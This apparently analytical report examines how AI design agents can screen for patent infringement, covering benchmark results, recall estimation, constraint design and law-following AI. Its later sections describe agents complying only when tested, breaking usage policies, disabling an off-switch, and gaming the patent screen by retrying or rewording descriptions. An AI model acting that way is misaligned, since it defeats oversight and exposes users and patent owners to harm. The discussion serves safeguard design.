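In October 2026, Stokel-Walker reported an expert warning that AI could put one copied or infringing design into thousands of chips unnoticed. This seems plausible, partly because some agents learn from their own work. ChipOmni extracts lessons from successful designs and adds them to a knowledge base for later tasks. If one of those lessons were a patented circuit, the agent could reuse it in every chip that needed something similar. The system of Krishna and colleagues prevents this kind of spread by keeping each customer's code and memories separate. But its customers still share the underlying language models, which may well produce the same design for each of them.

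Patent owners may not notice infringement for years, because they can't see inside a competitor's chip. Fraunhofer's *Detecting Chip-Level IP Infringement* (2026) notes that infringement is also hard to prove, especially for smaller companies. Selling a chip for three years without complaint is therefore little evidence that it doesn't infringe other people's patents. To check a chip for infringement, Fraunhofer EMFT, a German microelectronics institute, exposes its metal layers, scans them and converts the scans back into a layout file.

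By the time someone complains, a redesign may be very expensive. Krishna and colleagues note that preparing one chip design for manufacture can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a company can't replace the circuits in chips it has already sold. A search before manufacture costs far less. Their agent used tens of billions of tokens to design a fairly simple processor, while reading the claims of every US patent in force would take about 5 billion.

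Damages can be large when a company uses an infringing circuit in many products. In 2021 a Texas jury awarded VLSI $2.18 billion for infringement by a range of Intel processors, including $1.5 billion for the memory voltage patent. An appeals court later questioned how VLSI had calculated the damages, and an administrative tribunal invalidated one of the patents. In May 2026 VLSI was still trying to have that patent restored, according to Bloomberg Law's *VLSI Says ‘Mob’ Motive Erased Patent Behind Historic Verdict* (2026).

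## Estimating what a screen missed

When a screen finds no patent that covers a design, either no such patent exists or the screen missed one. The output is the same in both cases, so anyone who relies on a screen needs a separate estimate of how much it misses.

### A test on products that infringed

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues at Patsnap, a company that sells patent search tools, published PatentAgentBench, a set of 510 test cases for AI agents that do patent work. Sixty cases test freedom-to-operate (FTO) searches, and each is based on a court's finding that a product infringed one or more patents in China, the United States or Europe. The agent receives a description of the product's technical features, searches a commercial patent database and returns up to 100 patents. It passes only if it finds every patent the court held infringed and labels them all high risk.

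The team tested seven models, each in up to four harnesses (the programs that run a model and connect it to its tools). The best result was 33 of 60 cases (55.0%), which Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 each achieved in the Claude Code harness. With only 60 cases, the true pass rate for each of these three set-ups could be anywhere from about 42% to 67%.

The harness made a large difference. Kimi K3 passed 53.3% of the cases in one harness and 3.3% in another. In a case about a folding scooter, Claude Opus 5 ranked the infringed patent first among 89 results in Claude Code but left it out of 100 results in the Hermes harness. A builder should test the complete screen, because a model that scores well in someone else's harness may not score well in the builder's own.

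The appendix also gives partial results, and the percentages imply that the 60 cases involve 125 infringed patents. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code found 82 of them (65.6%) and labelled 76 high risk (60.8%). It therefore missed 43 patents in the search and underrated the risk of only six others. The average share found per case was higher, at 75.2%, because the agent did worse on products that infringed several patents. The highest per-case average for any set-up was 75.4%.

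A screen that marks each design as clear or flagged can do better than the pass rate suggests, since catching one infringed patent is enough to flag the product. On average, Claude Opus 5 labelled 72.5% of the infringed patents in each case high risk, so it missed all of them in at most 27.5% of cases. But a developer who designs around the one patent the screen found may still infringe another.

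There are several reasons to be careful with these scores:

- **Only patents from the lawsuit count.** The product may infringe other patents whose owners never sued, and an agent that misses those loses nothing. Patents that end up in court may also be easier or harder to find than the rest.
- **The models may already know the answers.** Court decisions are public, so a model may have read during training which patents a product infringed. Hu and colleagues report no check for this. A builder could use cases decided after the model's training data ends.
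- **The descriptions may be unusually helpful.** They come from court records, and a court describes a product mainly to compare it with the patent's claims. An agent's list of its own design's features would not have been written with the right patent in mind.
- **Flagging too much costs nothing.** An agent that labelled all 100 of its results high risk would score as well as one that labelled only the infringed patents.

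Nobody seems to have published scores on these cases for newer models. Hu and colleagues used one newer model, GPT-6 Sol, to grade some of the other tasks but did not test it. Patsnap's *PatentBench Research*, an overview of the company's product tests, lists an FTO test as in progress.

Patsnap's *PatentBench for Novelty Search* (2026) reports that the company's own agent found at least one of the key earlier documents in 85% of 340 cases, but only 37% of all the key documents. The corresponding figures for ChatGPT 5.6 were 72% and 31%. These are a vendor's figures, but the gap between the two measures is plausible. It matters a good deal for FTO because a search that usually finds something relevant can still miss most of the relevant documents.

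### Design rights and claim charts

The scores for design rights are far lower. Hu and colleagues gave the agents pictures of products from 80 Chinese and EU cases and asked for the registered designs that each product might infringe. The best set-up passed one case, or 1.3%. Each set-up had at least one of the right designs among its first 200 results in at most 5.0% of the cases.

This is probably due more to the test than to the models. The agents were instructed to describe the picture in words and search with that description, not with the image. One agent described a metal tool as hair-thinning scissors, with finger holes that were not in the picture, and so searched for the wrong product.

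In Patsnap's *PatentBench for Design FTO Search* (2026), the company's specialised agent had a correct result among its first 200 in 77% of 261 cases. The figures were 3.71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.93% for ChatGPT 5.4, both using ordinary web search. Patsnap designed the test and sells the winning agent, which is reason for some suspicion about the exact figures. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a screen for a product's appearance needs a tool that matches images.

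In the claim-charting test, the agent divides a patent claim into features, decides whether a comparison document discloses each one and cites the evidence. The main score is F1, which combines the share of the agent's entries that match the experts' chart with the share of the experts' entries that the agent reproduced. Claude Opus 5 in Hermes scored highest, at 55.1 out of 100. It was right 74.4% of the time about whether a feature was disclosed, so part of the difficulty was citing the right evidence.

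Some of the mistakes can cause false clearances. One claim concerned a siphon, and the comparison document showed a U-shaped part whose two legs served as the suction and outlet portions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised the legs but added a requirement for a separate partition, then marked the feature as absent.

Other charts were never finished. In the OpenClaw harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used its entire output allowance on reasoning in all 30 cases. A screen has to flag unfinished charts, because otherwise a failed run would look the same as a clearance.

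### Sampling the discarded patents

A lawyer can estimate how many patents a screen missed for a particular design by reading a random sample of the patents it discarded. A benchmark can't show this. Lawyers use the same method when they search large collections of documents for lawsuits. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion", as *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains.

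Suppose the screen discards 100,000 patents, and a lawyer reads 300 of them and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the discarded patents were relevant, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%.

With 95% confidence, then, at most about 1% of the 100,000 discarded patents, or 1,000 patents, are relevant. If the screen had found 20 relevant patents, its recall could be as low as 20 out of 1,020, or about 2%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that a small sample with no relevant documents can give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

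Larger samples help less than one might hope. The table shows how many of the 100,000 patents the lawyer would have to read, without finding a miss, to rule out a given number of misses with 95% confidence.

| Missed patents to rule out | Patents to read |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 or more | 300 |
| 100 or more | 3,000 |
| 10 or more | 26,000 |
| Even one | 95,000 |

The last row is the relevant one for freedom to operate. At Sichelman's average of 12 minutes per patent and $200 an hour, reviewing even the sample of 300 would cost $12,000. A language model could read the claims of all 100,000 patents for about $150 at the price assumed earlier, so sampling makes sense only as a check on the model's reading.

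Lawyers have sometimes expected too much of this method. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* this led to an odd fixation on the number 2,399. For 100,000 patents, though, an error of two percentage points is 2,000 patents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately such samples can measure recall.

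Sampling is much better at exposing a bad screen than at confirming a good one. If the lawyer finds even one relevant patent among the 300, the best estimate is that the screen missed about 333, and its builder should find out why. The lawyer could find mistakes quickly by starting with the patents the screen only just discarded, but that sample would not be random, so its results could not be scaled up to the other patents.

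### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for patents. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant patents and another finds 30, of which 20 are also in the first set. The second search found half of the first search's 40 patents. If it also found half of all the relevant patents, there must be

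40 × 30 / 20 = 60

in all. The two searches found 50 different patents between them, so about 10 are missing. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The calculation assumes that the second search is equally likely to find a patent whether or not the first one found it. In practice, both searches tend to find the patents with ordinary wording. If another 30 relevant patents use terms that neither search would pick up, the overlap and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 90 and the searches have missed 40. Running the same model twice is therefore a poor test. A keyword search and an embedding search are probably more independent, but both could still miss a patent that describes the design in another industry's terms.

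The estimate can also be too high. A search of chemical patents and a search of machine patents would share few results, so the formula would give a high estimate of missing patents even if each search had found everything in its field.

Many designs have only a few relevant patents, which makes the estimate unstable. If one search finds four patents and the other finds three, with two in common, the formula gives a total of six. With one in common it gives 12, and with none the estimate is undefined.

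A screen that runs more than two searches can use an estimate devised by the statistician Anne Chao. If f₁ is the number of relevant patents that exactly one search found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found, then the number still missing is roughly

f₁² / (2 f₂).

If five searches find 12 patents once and six patents twice, the estimate is 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 missing patents. The true number tends to be higher when some patents are harder to find than others, so it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

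*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses this idea to decide when reviewers can stop reading documents, and reports good results in simulations. Its optimistic version stops when the estimate itself shows that reviewers have found enough, and its conservative version uses the 95% confidence interval instead. The conservative version seems more suitable for FTO, where reading more patents takes little effort and missing one may be expensive.

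### Planting known patents

A builder can also test the screen on designs known to fall under particular patents, and count how often it finds and flags those patents. WIPO advises a simple version of this, which is to check whether a search finds the patents a company already knows about. PatentAgentBench's FTO test works the same way and takes its correct answers from court rulings.

A company could take test cases from its own patents and the products they cover, patents it has licensed, or products whose makers list their patents on the packaging. It could also ask engineers to design something new that fits an existing claim, much as people did with molecules for the PatentFinder test.

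Planting measures recall directly, so it gives a much stronger result than sampling the same number of cases. If the screen flags all 300 planted patents, then with 95% confidence it misses at most about 1% of patents like them. By contrast, the sample of 300 discarded patents was compatible with a recall of 2%. Even a small test can be informative. If the screen flags 18 of 20 planted patents, its recall on such patents is probably between 68% and 99%.

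The estimate applies only to patents like the planted ones. People tend to plant patents they know, which may be easier to find, so the set should include some from unexpected fields and some with strange wording. Someone who has not read the patent should write the product description, because borrowing the patent's terms would make the search too easy. The builder also needs to hold some cases back from the developers, because if they keep adjusting a screen until it finds every planted patent, its score on those patents no longer predicts how it will do on others.

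For most screens, planting seems the best place to start. It tests the search and the comparison together, and the builder can easily repeat it whenever the model or the harness changes. Comparing two searches is more useful for a particular design that is about to go into production.

### From error rates to false clearances

A screen has to find a covering patent and then recognise that it covers the design, so the two success rates multiply. Suppose the search finds 90% of covering patents and the comparison recognises 84% of those, which is about the rate that Shi and colleagues report for PatentFinder. The screen then catches

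0.90 × 0.84 = 75.6%

of covering patents and misses 24.4%. If 200 designs are each covered by one patent, about 49 of them will get past the screen.

The 90% is generous. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested found 48.7% of the patents and papers that examiners had cited, and at that rate the screen would miss 59% of covering patents. The multiplication assumes that patents which are hard to find are no harder to recognise. If they are harder, the search and the comparison would miss more of the same patents, and the total loss would be a little smaller.

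False alarms add up separately. Suppose the search returns 500 candidate patents for a design and only one really covers it. PatentFinder wrongly flagged 15.4% of the uncovered molecules in its test, so it would raise

499 × 0.154 ≈ 77

false alarms. Only about one flag in 90 would be correct. If a lawyer spent an hour on each at $200, checking a single design would cost about $15,500.

The next table compares this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which caught more of the covered molecules in the same test but also flagged far more of the uncovered ones. For both rows, we assume the search finds 90% of covering patents.

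| Comparison method | Covering patents missed | Covered designs missed, out of 200 | False alarms per design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatentFinder | 24.4% | 49 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.9% | 22 | 337 |

With either method, almost every design would have at least one flag, including the 49 or 22 whose covering patent the screen missed. The flags on those designs would point to the wrong patents, so a lawyer would correctly dismiss them all and clear designs that other patents cover.

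The real number of false alarms should be lower, because many of the 500 candidates would be easier to rule out than the near misses in the test. But to average no more than one false alarm per design, the comparison could wrongly flag at most one in 500 of the patents that don't cover the design. A builder should therefore plant designs that narrowly avoid a claim as well as designs that fall under one. PatentAgentBench's FTO score gives no information about the false alarm rate.

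It helps to know which step loses more patents. In the example, raising the search from 90% to 99% would reduce the misses from 24.4% to 16.8%, while raising the comparison from 84% to 99% would reduce them to 10.9%. In PatentAgentBench, by contrast, most of Claude Opus 5's losses came from the search.

### How well people search

Professional searchers also miss a great deal. In *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. III. Searchers, Searches, and Overlap*, Saracevic and Kantor (1988) gave each of 40 research questions to five experienced searchers. On average, two searchers given the same question shared only 17% of their results, and more than half of the pairs shared 5% or less.

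Saracevic and Kantor's own team then ran four more searches per question, and the people who had asked the questions judged the results. A typical professional search found about 20% of the relevant items that the nine searches found together.

The published counts make it possible to try the two-search method on real data. Over all 40 questions, the professionals found 1,897 relevant or partly relevant items and the team found 1,691, with 797 in common. The estimated total is

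1,897 × 1,691 / 797 ≈ 4,025.

The nine searches found 2,791 different items and probably missed at least 1,200 more. The team found 894 relevant items that none of the five professionals had found, so relying on the professionals' results alone would have given a false sense of completeness.

Items that several searchers found were more likely to be relevant, so such patents are worth reading first. But 72% of the relevant items were each found by only one of the five professionals, so a screen should not discard a patent because only one of its searches returned it.

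The team also found that searches based on a recording of the person explaining the problem retrieved 32% of the relevant items, compared with 18% for searches that used only the words of the written question. An FTO screen may similarly do better if its input describes what the design is for as well as what it consists of.

These searches took about half an hour each and covered general literature in 1980s databases. A proper FTO search takes much longer and should find more. Studies of patent examiners are closer to the task. *Peer Search Collaboration Pilot* (Such, 2019) describes a trial at the US patent office in which pairs of examiners searched the same application independently. In 78% of their survey answers, examiners said their partner had found a relevant document they had missed. The most common explanation was a different search strategy (51%), followed by a different interpretation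 of the claims (32%). Most of these applications were ones an examiner wanted help with, so they may have been harder than average.

The extra documents did not significantly increase the share of applications that the examiners rejected because of earlier publications. This result is less reassuring for freedom to operate (FTO), where each extra patent could matter.

In a larger trial, examiners at the world's five biggest patent offices collaborated on 468 international applications. One office searched first, then examiners at the others read its report and suggested additions. According to the European Patent Office's *IP5 PCT Collaborative Search and Examination* (2022), 70% of the final reports contained new citations, and 53% contained new citations of the kinds that can count against an application. The average number of citations rose from 6.1 to 8.1. Because the later examiners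 had read the first report, their results can't be used in the two-search formula. The European Patent Office also cautions that more citations do not necessarily make a better report.

None of these studies measured FTO searches, and Hu and colleagues did not give their 60 cases to human searchers, so it is unclear whether a patent lawyer would do better or worse than the 55.0% pass rate. Giving the same cases to a professional search firm would answer this, but at Landau's estimate of $25,000 per search, it would cost $1.5 million.

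## Writing the rights of others into the agent's constraints

Whoever builds the screen has to turn its results into a constraint, a condition that the agent's actions must meet whatever its goal is. For patents, the ideal condition is easy to state, but nobody can check whether the agent meets it.

### The ideal constraint and a workable one

Suppose an agent plans an act a, such as making a gram of a compound in Germany next month. Let L(a) be the set of claims that are in force in that country on that date, apply to that kind of act, and lie outside any licence the user holds. The ideal constraint is that

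for every planned act a and every claim c in L(a), at least one element of c is absent from a.

Here, a includes the design and the steps the agent takes, because some patents claim methods of designing or manufacturing. "Absent" means absent under the broadest reasonable reading of the claim, with no equivalent in its place. L(a) includes claims that a court might later find invalid, because they bind people until then.

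An agent that had to verify this condition would never act. L(a) contains claims that no search has found and, for acts planned years ahead, claims that nobody has written yet. A workable version treats the claims that the search found separately from the rest:

1. For every claim found, the agent's record names an absent element and gives the evidence.
2. The estimated probability that any other claim in L(a) covers the act is at most ε, a small number that the builder chooses.

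The first requirement alone would reward a poor search, because an agent that finds no claims has nothing to record. The second prevents this as long as the estimate rises when the search gets weaker.

A record for the drawer damper discussed earlier might look like this, if the agent had also removed the rubber cap:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Planned act | Make 500 dampers in Ohio in March 2027 |
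| Claim | Claim 1 of the damper patent |
| Absent element | Rubber cap on the outer end of the piston |
| Evidence | The parts list and the 3D model show a bare piston |
| Broadest reading considered | Any soft covering on the end of the piston |
| Possible equivalent | None, because nothing cushions that end |
| Date of search | February 1, 2027 |

If the agent sets a claim aside for another reason, such as a licence or an expiry date, it should record that reason too, because licences can end.

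To estimate the probability in the second requirement, suppose that patents cover 10% of an agent's designs. Let s be the share of those covered designs for which the search returns none of the covering claims. If the agent compared designs with claims perfectly, the chance that a patent covers a design that passed the comparison would be

0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9).

To keep this at 1% or less, s can be at most 9.1%. A builder could support that figure with 95% confidence by planting 32 designs that known patents cover, provided the search found a covering claim for every one. A cap of 0.1% would take more than 330 planted designs. If patents covered 30% of the designs instead of 10%, the 1% cap would take 126. Nobody knows the true share in advance, so it is sensible to assume a high share in a crowded field.

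Current agents probably don't meet a 1% cap. In up to 27.5% of the court cases in Patsnap's test, Claude Opus 5 labeled none of the infringed patents high risk. If s were that high, the chance would be about 3%.

This constraint covers only patents. It doesn't work for design rights, because they have no elements that could be absent. For copyright, the builder needs the checks for copying and the clean-room guarantees described earlier.

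### Hard rule, penalty or probability cap

A hard rule forbids any act that fails the test, however valuable. A penalty subtracts the expected cost of infringement from the agent's objective and lets the agent weigh that cost against the act's value. A probability cap allows any act whose estimated chance of infringing is within a set limit.

These can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent has three chip designs, and the builder sets the cost of infringement at $20 million. Design A appears to meet every element of a claim the search found, although the claim's wording leaves some doubt. The risk for B and C comes only from claims the search may have missed.

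| Design | Profit | Chance of infringing | Profit minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $12 million | 40% | $4 million |
| B | $4 million | 3% | $3.4 million |
| C | $3 million | 0.5% | $2.9 million |

With the penalty, the agent chooses A. A hard rule on found claims excludes A, so the agent chooses B. Adding a 1% cap for unfound claims also excludes B, which leaves C. The penalty could also lead to B or C, because the choice depends on the cost the builder sets, and nobody knows the right figure before a lawsuit. The agent would switch to B at $30 million and to C at anything over $40 million.

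Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer penalties to constraints for handling side effects in general. In their example, a constraint against irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, while a penalty would let a large enough reward outweigh the damage. But they accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, and a claim that the search has found comes fairly close to meeting that condition.

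Patent law also gives a reason to prefer a hard rule over a penalty for found claims. A patent owner can refuse to license a competitor, whereas a penalty effectively lets the agent grant itself a licence at a price the builder made up. But companies sometimes sell products despite a doubtful patent, and a hard rule would prevent this unless a person could override it.

A fixed penalty also doesn't guarantee any particular rate of infringement. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) shows that adjusting the penalty's weight after each observed violation can hold the rate near a chosen target. These adjustments would come too late for patents, because owners may take years to complain.

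It therefore seems best to combine a hard rule against infringing the claims found with a cap on the risk of infringing any others. The cap has to depend on how many designs the agent will release. If the cap is 1% per design, 1,000 designs would include up to ten infringing ones on average. Keeping the expected number at one or below would require an average risk of at most 0.1% per design.

### Measuring change in the world

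A constraint on claims still depends on finding them. AI safety researchers have looked for ways to avoid side effects without listing what to protect, and these methods would be very useful here if they worked for patents.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general, or limiting how much the agent may change. It warns that an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state would also try to stop people from changing things.

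Krakovna and colleagues study this kind of penalty in detail. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × d(x, b),

where x is the current state of the world, b is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them and β sets the strength of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- **The starting state.** In a simulated sushi restaurant, this baseline leads the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.
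- **The state if the agent had never acted.** In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.
- **The state if the agent had skipped only its last action.** This avoids both problems, provided the agent also compares what would happen later in each case.

For d, they propose relative reachability. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually in between if the journey takes several steps. Then

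d(x, b) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0).

The penalty is large when an action puts many states out of reach. Pushing a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out, brings a larger penalty than pushing it along a wall.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals in place of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could expect on that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

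Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

which the agent scales, multiplies by a weight and subtracts from its reward. The goals can be random. In one simple grid world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect, apparently because an action that interferes with one goal tends to interfere with many others. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so that the agent has less reason to gain options by avoiding shutdown.

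Suppose an agent can make a gram of compound P or a gram of compound Q with the same equipment and similar reagents. A patent on P expires tomorrow, and one on Q expired last year. Only making P would infringe today, but the physical changes are much the same, so both methods would penalise the two roughly equally. They would also penalise making P equally today and tomorrow.

The builder could add "this act infringes a patent" to the description of the world's state. The measures would then register infringement, but working out whether the statement is true still requires the same search and claim chart.

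Some baselines also let an agent infringe a patent and avoid most of the penalty. If the agent is penalised for how much the world differs from one in which it never acted, it could make compound P, run its tests and then destroy the sample, which would remove most of that difference. It would still have infringed under the US statute by making the compound.

These methods could penalize infringement for its later effects, since a lawsuit may stop the user from selling the product and put many of the user's goals out of reach. But that penalty would depend on whether the owner finds out, so infringement that nobody is likely to notice would carry almost no penalty. The agent would also have to look far ahead. The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested looked nine steps ahead, and a version without planning disabled an off-switch because the effect of doing so came too late.

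*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes how hard it is in practice to choose the baseline, measure of difference and strength of an impact penalty. For patents, the baseline is fairly easy to choose, because an agent that does nothing does not infringe any patent. The main problem is the measure, since infringement depends on the patent's text, the date and the country.

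### Measuring effects on other people

Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, build agents that take such harm into account. When the agent finishes its task, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the expected future reward of others,

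leaving out the discount for time. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how selfish the agent is. It doesn't need to know exactly who the others are or what they want, only a probability distribution over how much they might value each outcome.

One variant considers only whoever would value the outcome least. Another gives the agent no credit for making others better off than they were at the start, so it tries to avoid harm but not to help. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that even then, the agent may cause some harm and do just enough good to make up for it.

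This approach suits patents better than measuring physical change, because the patent owner is one of the others. But the owner's loss is a poor guide to whether an act infringes:

| What the agent's damper does | Owner's loss | Does it infringe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beats the owner's damper with a design outside the claims | $10 million in lost sales | No |
| Uses an invention that the owner patented but never sold | $50,000 in lost licence fees | Yes |

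A caring agent would be much more reluctant to compete lawfully than to infringe. The estimate could still help a company decide which flagged patents a lawyer should read first.

### Asking about what the instructions left out

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh instead have the agent ask the user what it may change. The agent divides the features of its surroundings into free ones, which it may change, locked ones, which it may not, and unknown ones. It treats an unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise.

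In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes go through a door that the robot may not be allowed to open, and two of them also require moving a box. The room contains another box and another door, but the robot has no reason to ask about them because no sensible route would change them. This leaves four of the six unknown features to ask about.

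If the agent can ask only a few questions, it chooses the ones that leave it with the smallest regret in the worst case. Suppose it has three damper designs:

- Design A is worth 10 if patent P doesn't cover it.
- Design B is worth 8 if patent Q doesn't cover it.
- Design C is worth 5 and is clear of every claim found.

If the agent asks about P and learns that P covers A, it has to use C. Asking about Q instead could have let it use B and gain 3. If it asks about Q and learns that Q covers B, asking about P instead could have gained it 5. It should therefore ask about P, because the possible regret is smaller.

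This is a good way to decide which claims to send to a lawyer. Treating every doubtful claim as blocking is the same as the hard rule. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang and colleagues also consider an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. The agent asks as few questions as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists, which could keep a design agent from refining a design that no answer would clear.

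However, the method assumes that the agent has a complete list of features and that the user knows the answers. An agent can't ask about a claim it hasn't found, and treating every unfound claim as locked would bring back the ideal constraint, under which the agent never acts. The user may not know the answers either, since even a lawyer can often give only an opinion on whether a claim covers a design.

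### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their users ask them to or would benefit. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might do their users more harm than good. A henchman resembles the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of its penalties. The alternative is to treat legal rules as standards to follow, which the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view.

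A design agent with only a penalty in its objective will violate others' rights when the gain outweighs the penalty, while one with a hard rule behaves more like someone who accepts the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can already read laws, look up changes and reason about how a law applies, whereas earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code. They also argue that relying on liability afterwards is risky, because an agent doesn't fear prison or a lawsuit as a person does. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that laws make better constraints than moral values in several respects. Legislatures enact laws democratically, laws come from known sources and are usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about them.

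This case is weaker for patents than for most laws. A legislature enacts patent law, but applicants draft the claims, and a court may take years to settle what a claim means. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is much more important for agents to follow the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law than niche areas of law, and that the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. They are also open to agents taking some legal risk, which fits a probability cap better than a demand for certainty.

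Their discussion of uncertain law is more directly useful. One option is for the agent to predict how a court would rule, but the prediction must leave out the chance that the agent could bribe a judge or hide evidence. Similarly, a design agent should estimate the chance that a patent claim covers the design and ignore the chance that the patent owner will notice or sue. For a circuit deep inside a chip, the chance that a claim covers it might be 60%, while the chance that the owner will notice or sue might be 1%.

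Participants at the workshop raised several objections to law-following AI. One was that automatic compliance is close to perfect enforcement, so rules that authorities seldom enforce would start to restrict what people can do. This objection applies strongly to patents, since many owners never enforce theirs. An agent that avoided all of these unenforced patents would give up useful designs to protect owners who might not object to the infringement.

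Designers also have to choose how an agent interprets the law, for example by its wording or its purpose, and whom it favors when the law is unclear. An agent that clears a design only if it avoids infringement under the broadest reasonable reading of each patent claim resolves every doubt in the patent owner's favor. That is prudent for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but questionable as a policy for everyone. Some participants also worried that giving legal duties to AI systems would distract attention from their developers. A company should still be responsible for an infringing product even if its agent was supposed to follow the law.

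Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent that follows only the letter of the law may defeat the law's purpose by choosing the nearest option that the wording doesn't forbid. But following the spirit of the law requires the kind of value judgements that law-following AI was supposed to avoid. This objection has less force for patents, because finding the nearest design outside a claim is ordinary, lawful engineering, and in many countries the doctrine of equivalents covers substitutes that come too close. The danger is that the agent finds a design that passes the patent screen but that a court would find to be within the claim.

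Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law during tests and breaks it once oversight weakens. Current agents sometimes break rules even in tests. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that all 16 models tested performed actions that their providers' usage policies forbid, at rates from 2% for Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. Nine did so in most runs.

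An instruction to respect patents is therefore not enough. A separate program that the agent cannot edit should release a design to the laboratory, factory or test server only when the record is complete. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations of legal compliance in real-world settings. For design agents, such an evaluation would have to test whether the agent stops when it finds a blocking claim, which PatentAgentBench does not test.

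### Requiring two absent elements

The program can only be as reliable as the entries in the record. If a design meets all eight elements of a claim and the screen has an independent 5% chance of wrongly calling each one absent, it falsely clears the design 34% of the time, as calculated earlier. Requiring two absent elements reduces this considerably. The screen then has to make at least two mistakes, which happens with probability

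1 − 0.95⁸ − 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 5.7%.

The margin also gives some protection against the doctrine of equivalents, because a court would have to find an equivalent for both missing elements.

But the screen also rejects many designs that lack only one element, even though they don't literally infringe. The next table assumes that, for each absent element, the screen also has an independent 5% chance of failing to detect that it is absent.

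| Elements really absent, out of eight | Cleared if one must be absent | Cleared if two must be absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | 5.7% |
| One | 97% | 29% |
| Two | 99.8% | 93% |

Under the stricter rule, the screen rejects 71% of the designs that lack exactly one element. The other 29% pass only because the screen makes a mistake about another element.

These losses add up when a search returns many claims. Suppose it returns 100 for each design, and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being one from which the design lacks only one element. Only about 13% of designs would then lack at least two elements of every claim. An agent with 10,000 candidates might still have plenty left, but a company with one nearly finished product would not. For a nearly finished design, it makes more sense to send a lawyer the claims from which only one element is missing.

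The margin doesn't suit every claim. A claim to one specific compound may have only one element, and a claim with three elements leaves little room to avoid two. The gain also disappears if the screen's mistakes on the two elements always occur together, because the false clearance rate is then 5% under either rule. It therefore helps to draw the evidence for the two elements from different sources, such as the parts list for one and a simulation for the other.

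### Optimising against the screen

These error rates apply to designs the agent produced without regard to the screen. Once the agent has to pass the screen, it will tend to produce designs that the screen misclassifies.

Suppose an agent generates 10,000 candidate designs, and patents cover 10% of them. The screen passes 25% of the covered designs and wrongly flags 15% of the others. If the agent then optimises its designs to pass the screen, the share of covered designs that pass might rise to 60%.

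| | Covered designs that pass | Other designs that pass | Share of survivors that patents cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary candidates | 250 | 7,650 | 3.2% |
| Candidates optimised against the screen | 600 | 7,650 | 7.3% |

The 60% is an assumption, but an agent could reach a similar figure just by trying again. If it submits each flagged design up to three times with a new description, and the screen's mistakes are independent each time, the chance that a covered design passes is

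1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

Retries would also recover nearly all the designs that the screen had wrongly flagged, so the covered share would be slightly lower, at about 6%.

Amodei and colleagues call this kind of problem reward hacking: satisfying the formal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras. A design agent might similarly leave the rubber cap out of its summary, or call the coil spring "a resilient return member" because that phrase lowers a similarity score. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive. If its training rewards designs that pass, it will learn whatever descriptions make them pass.

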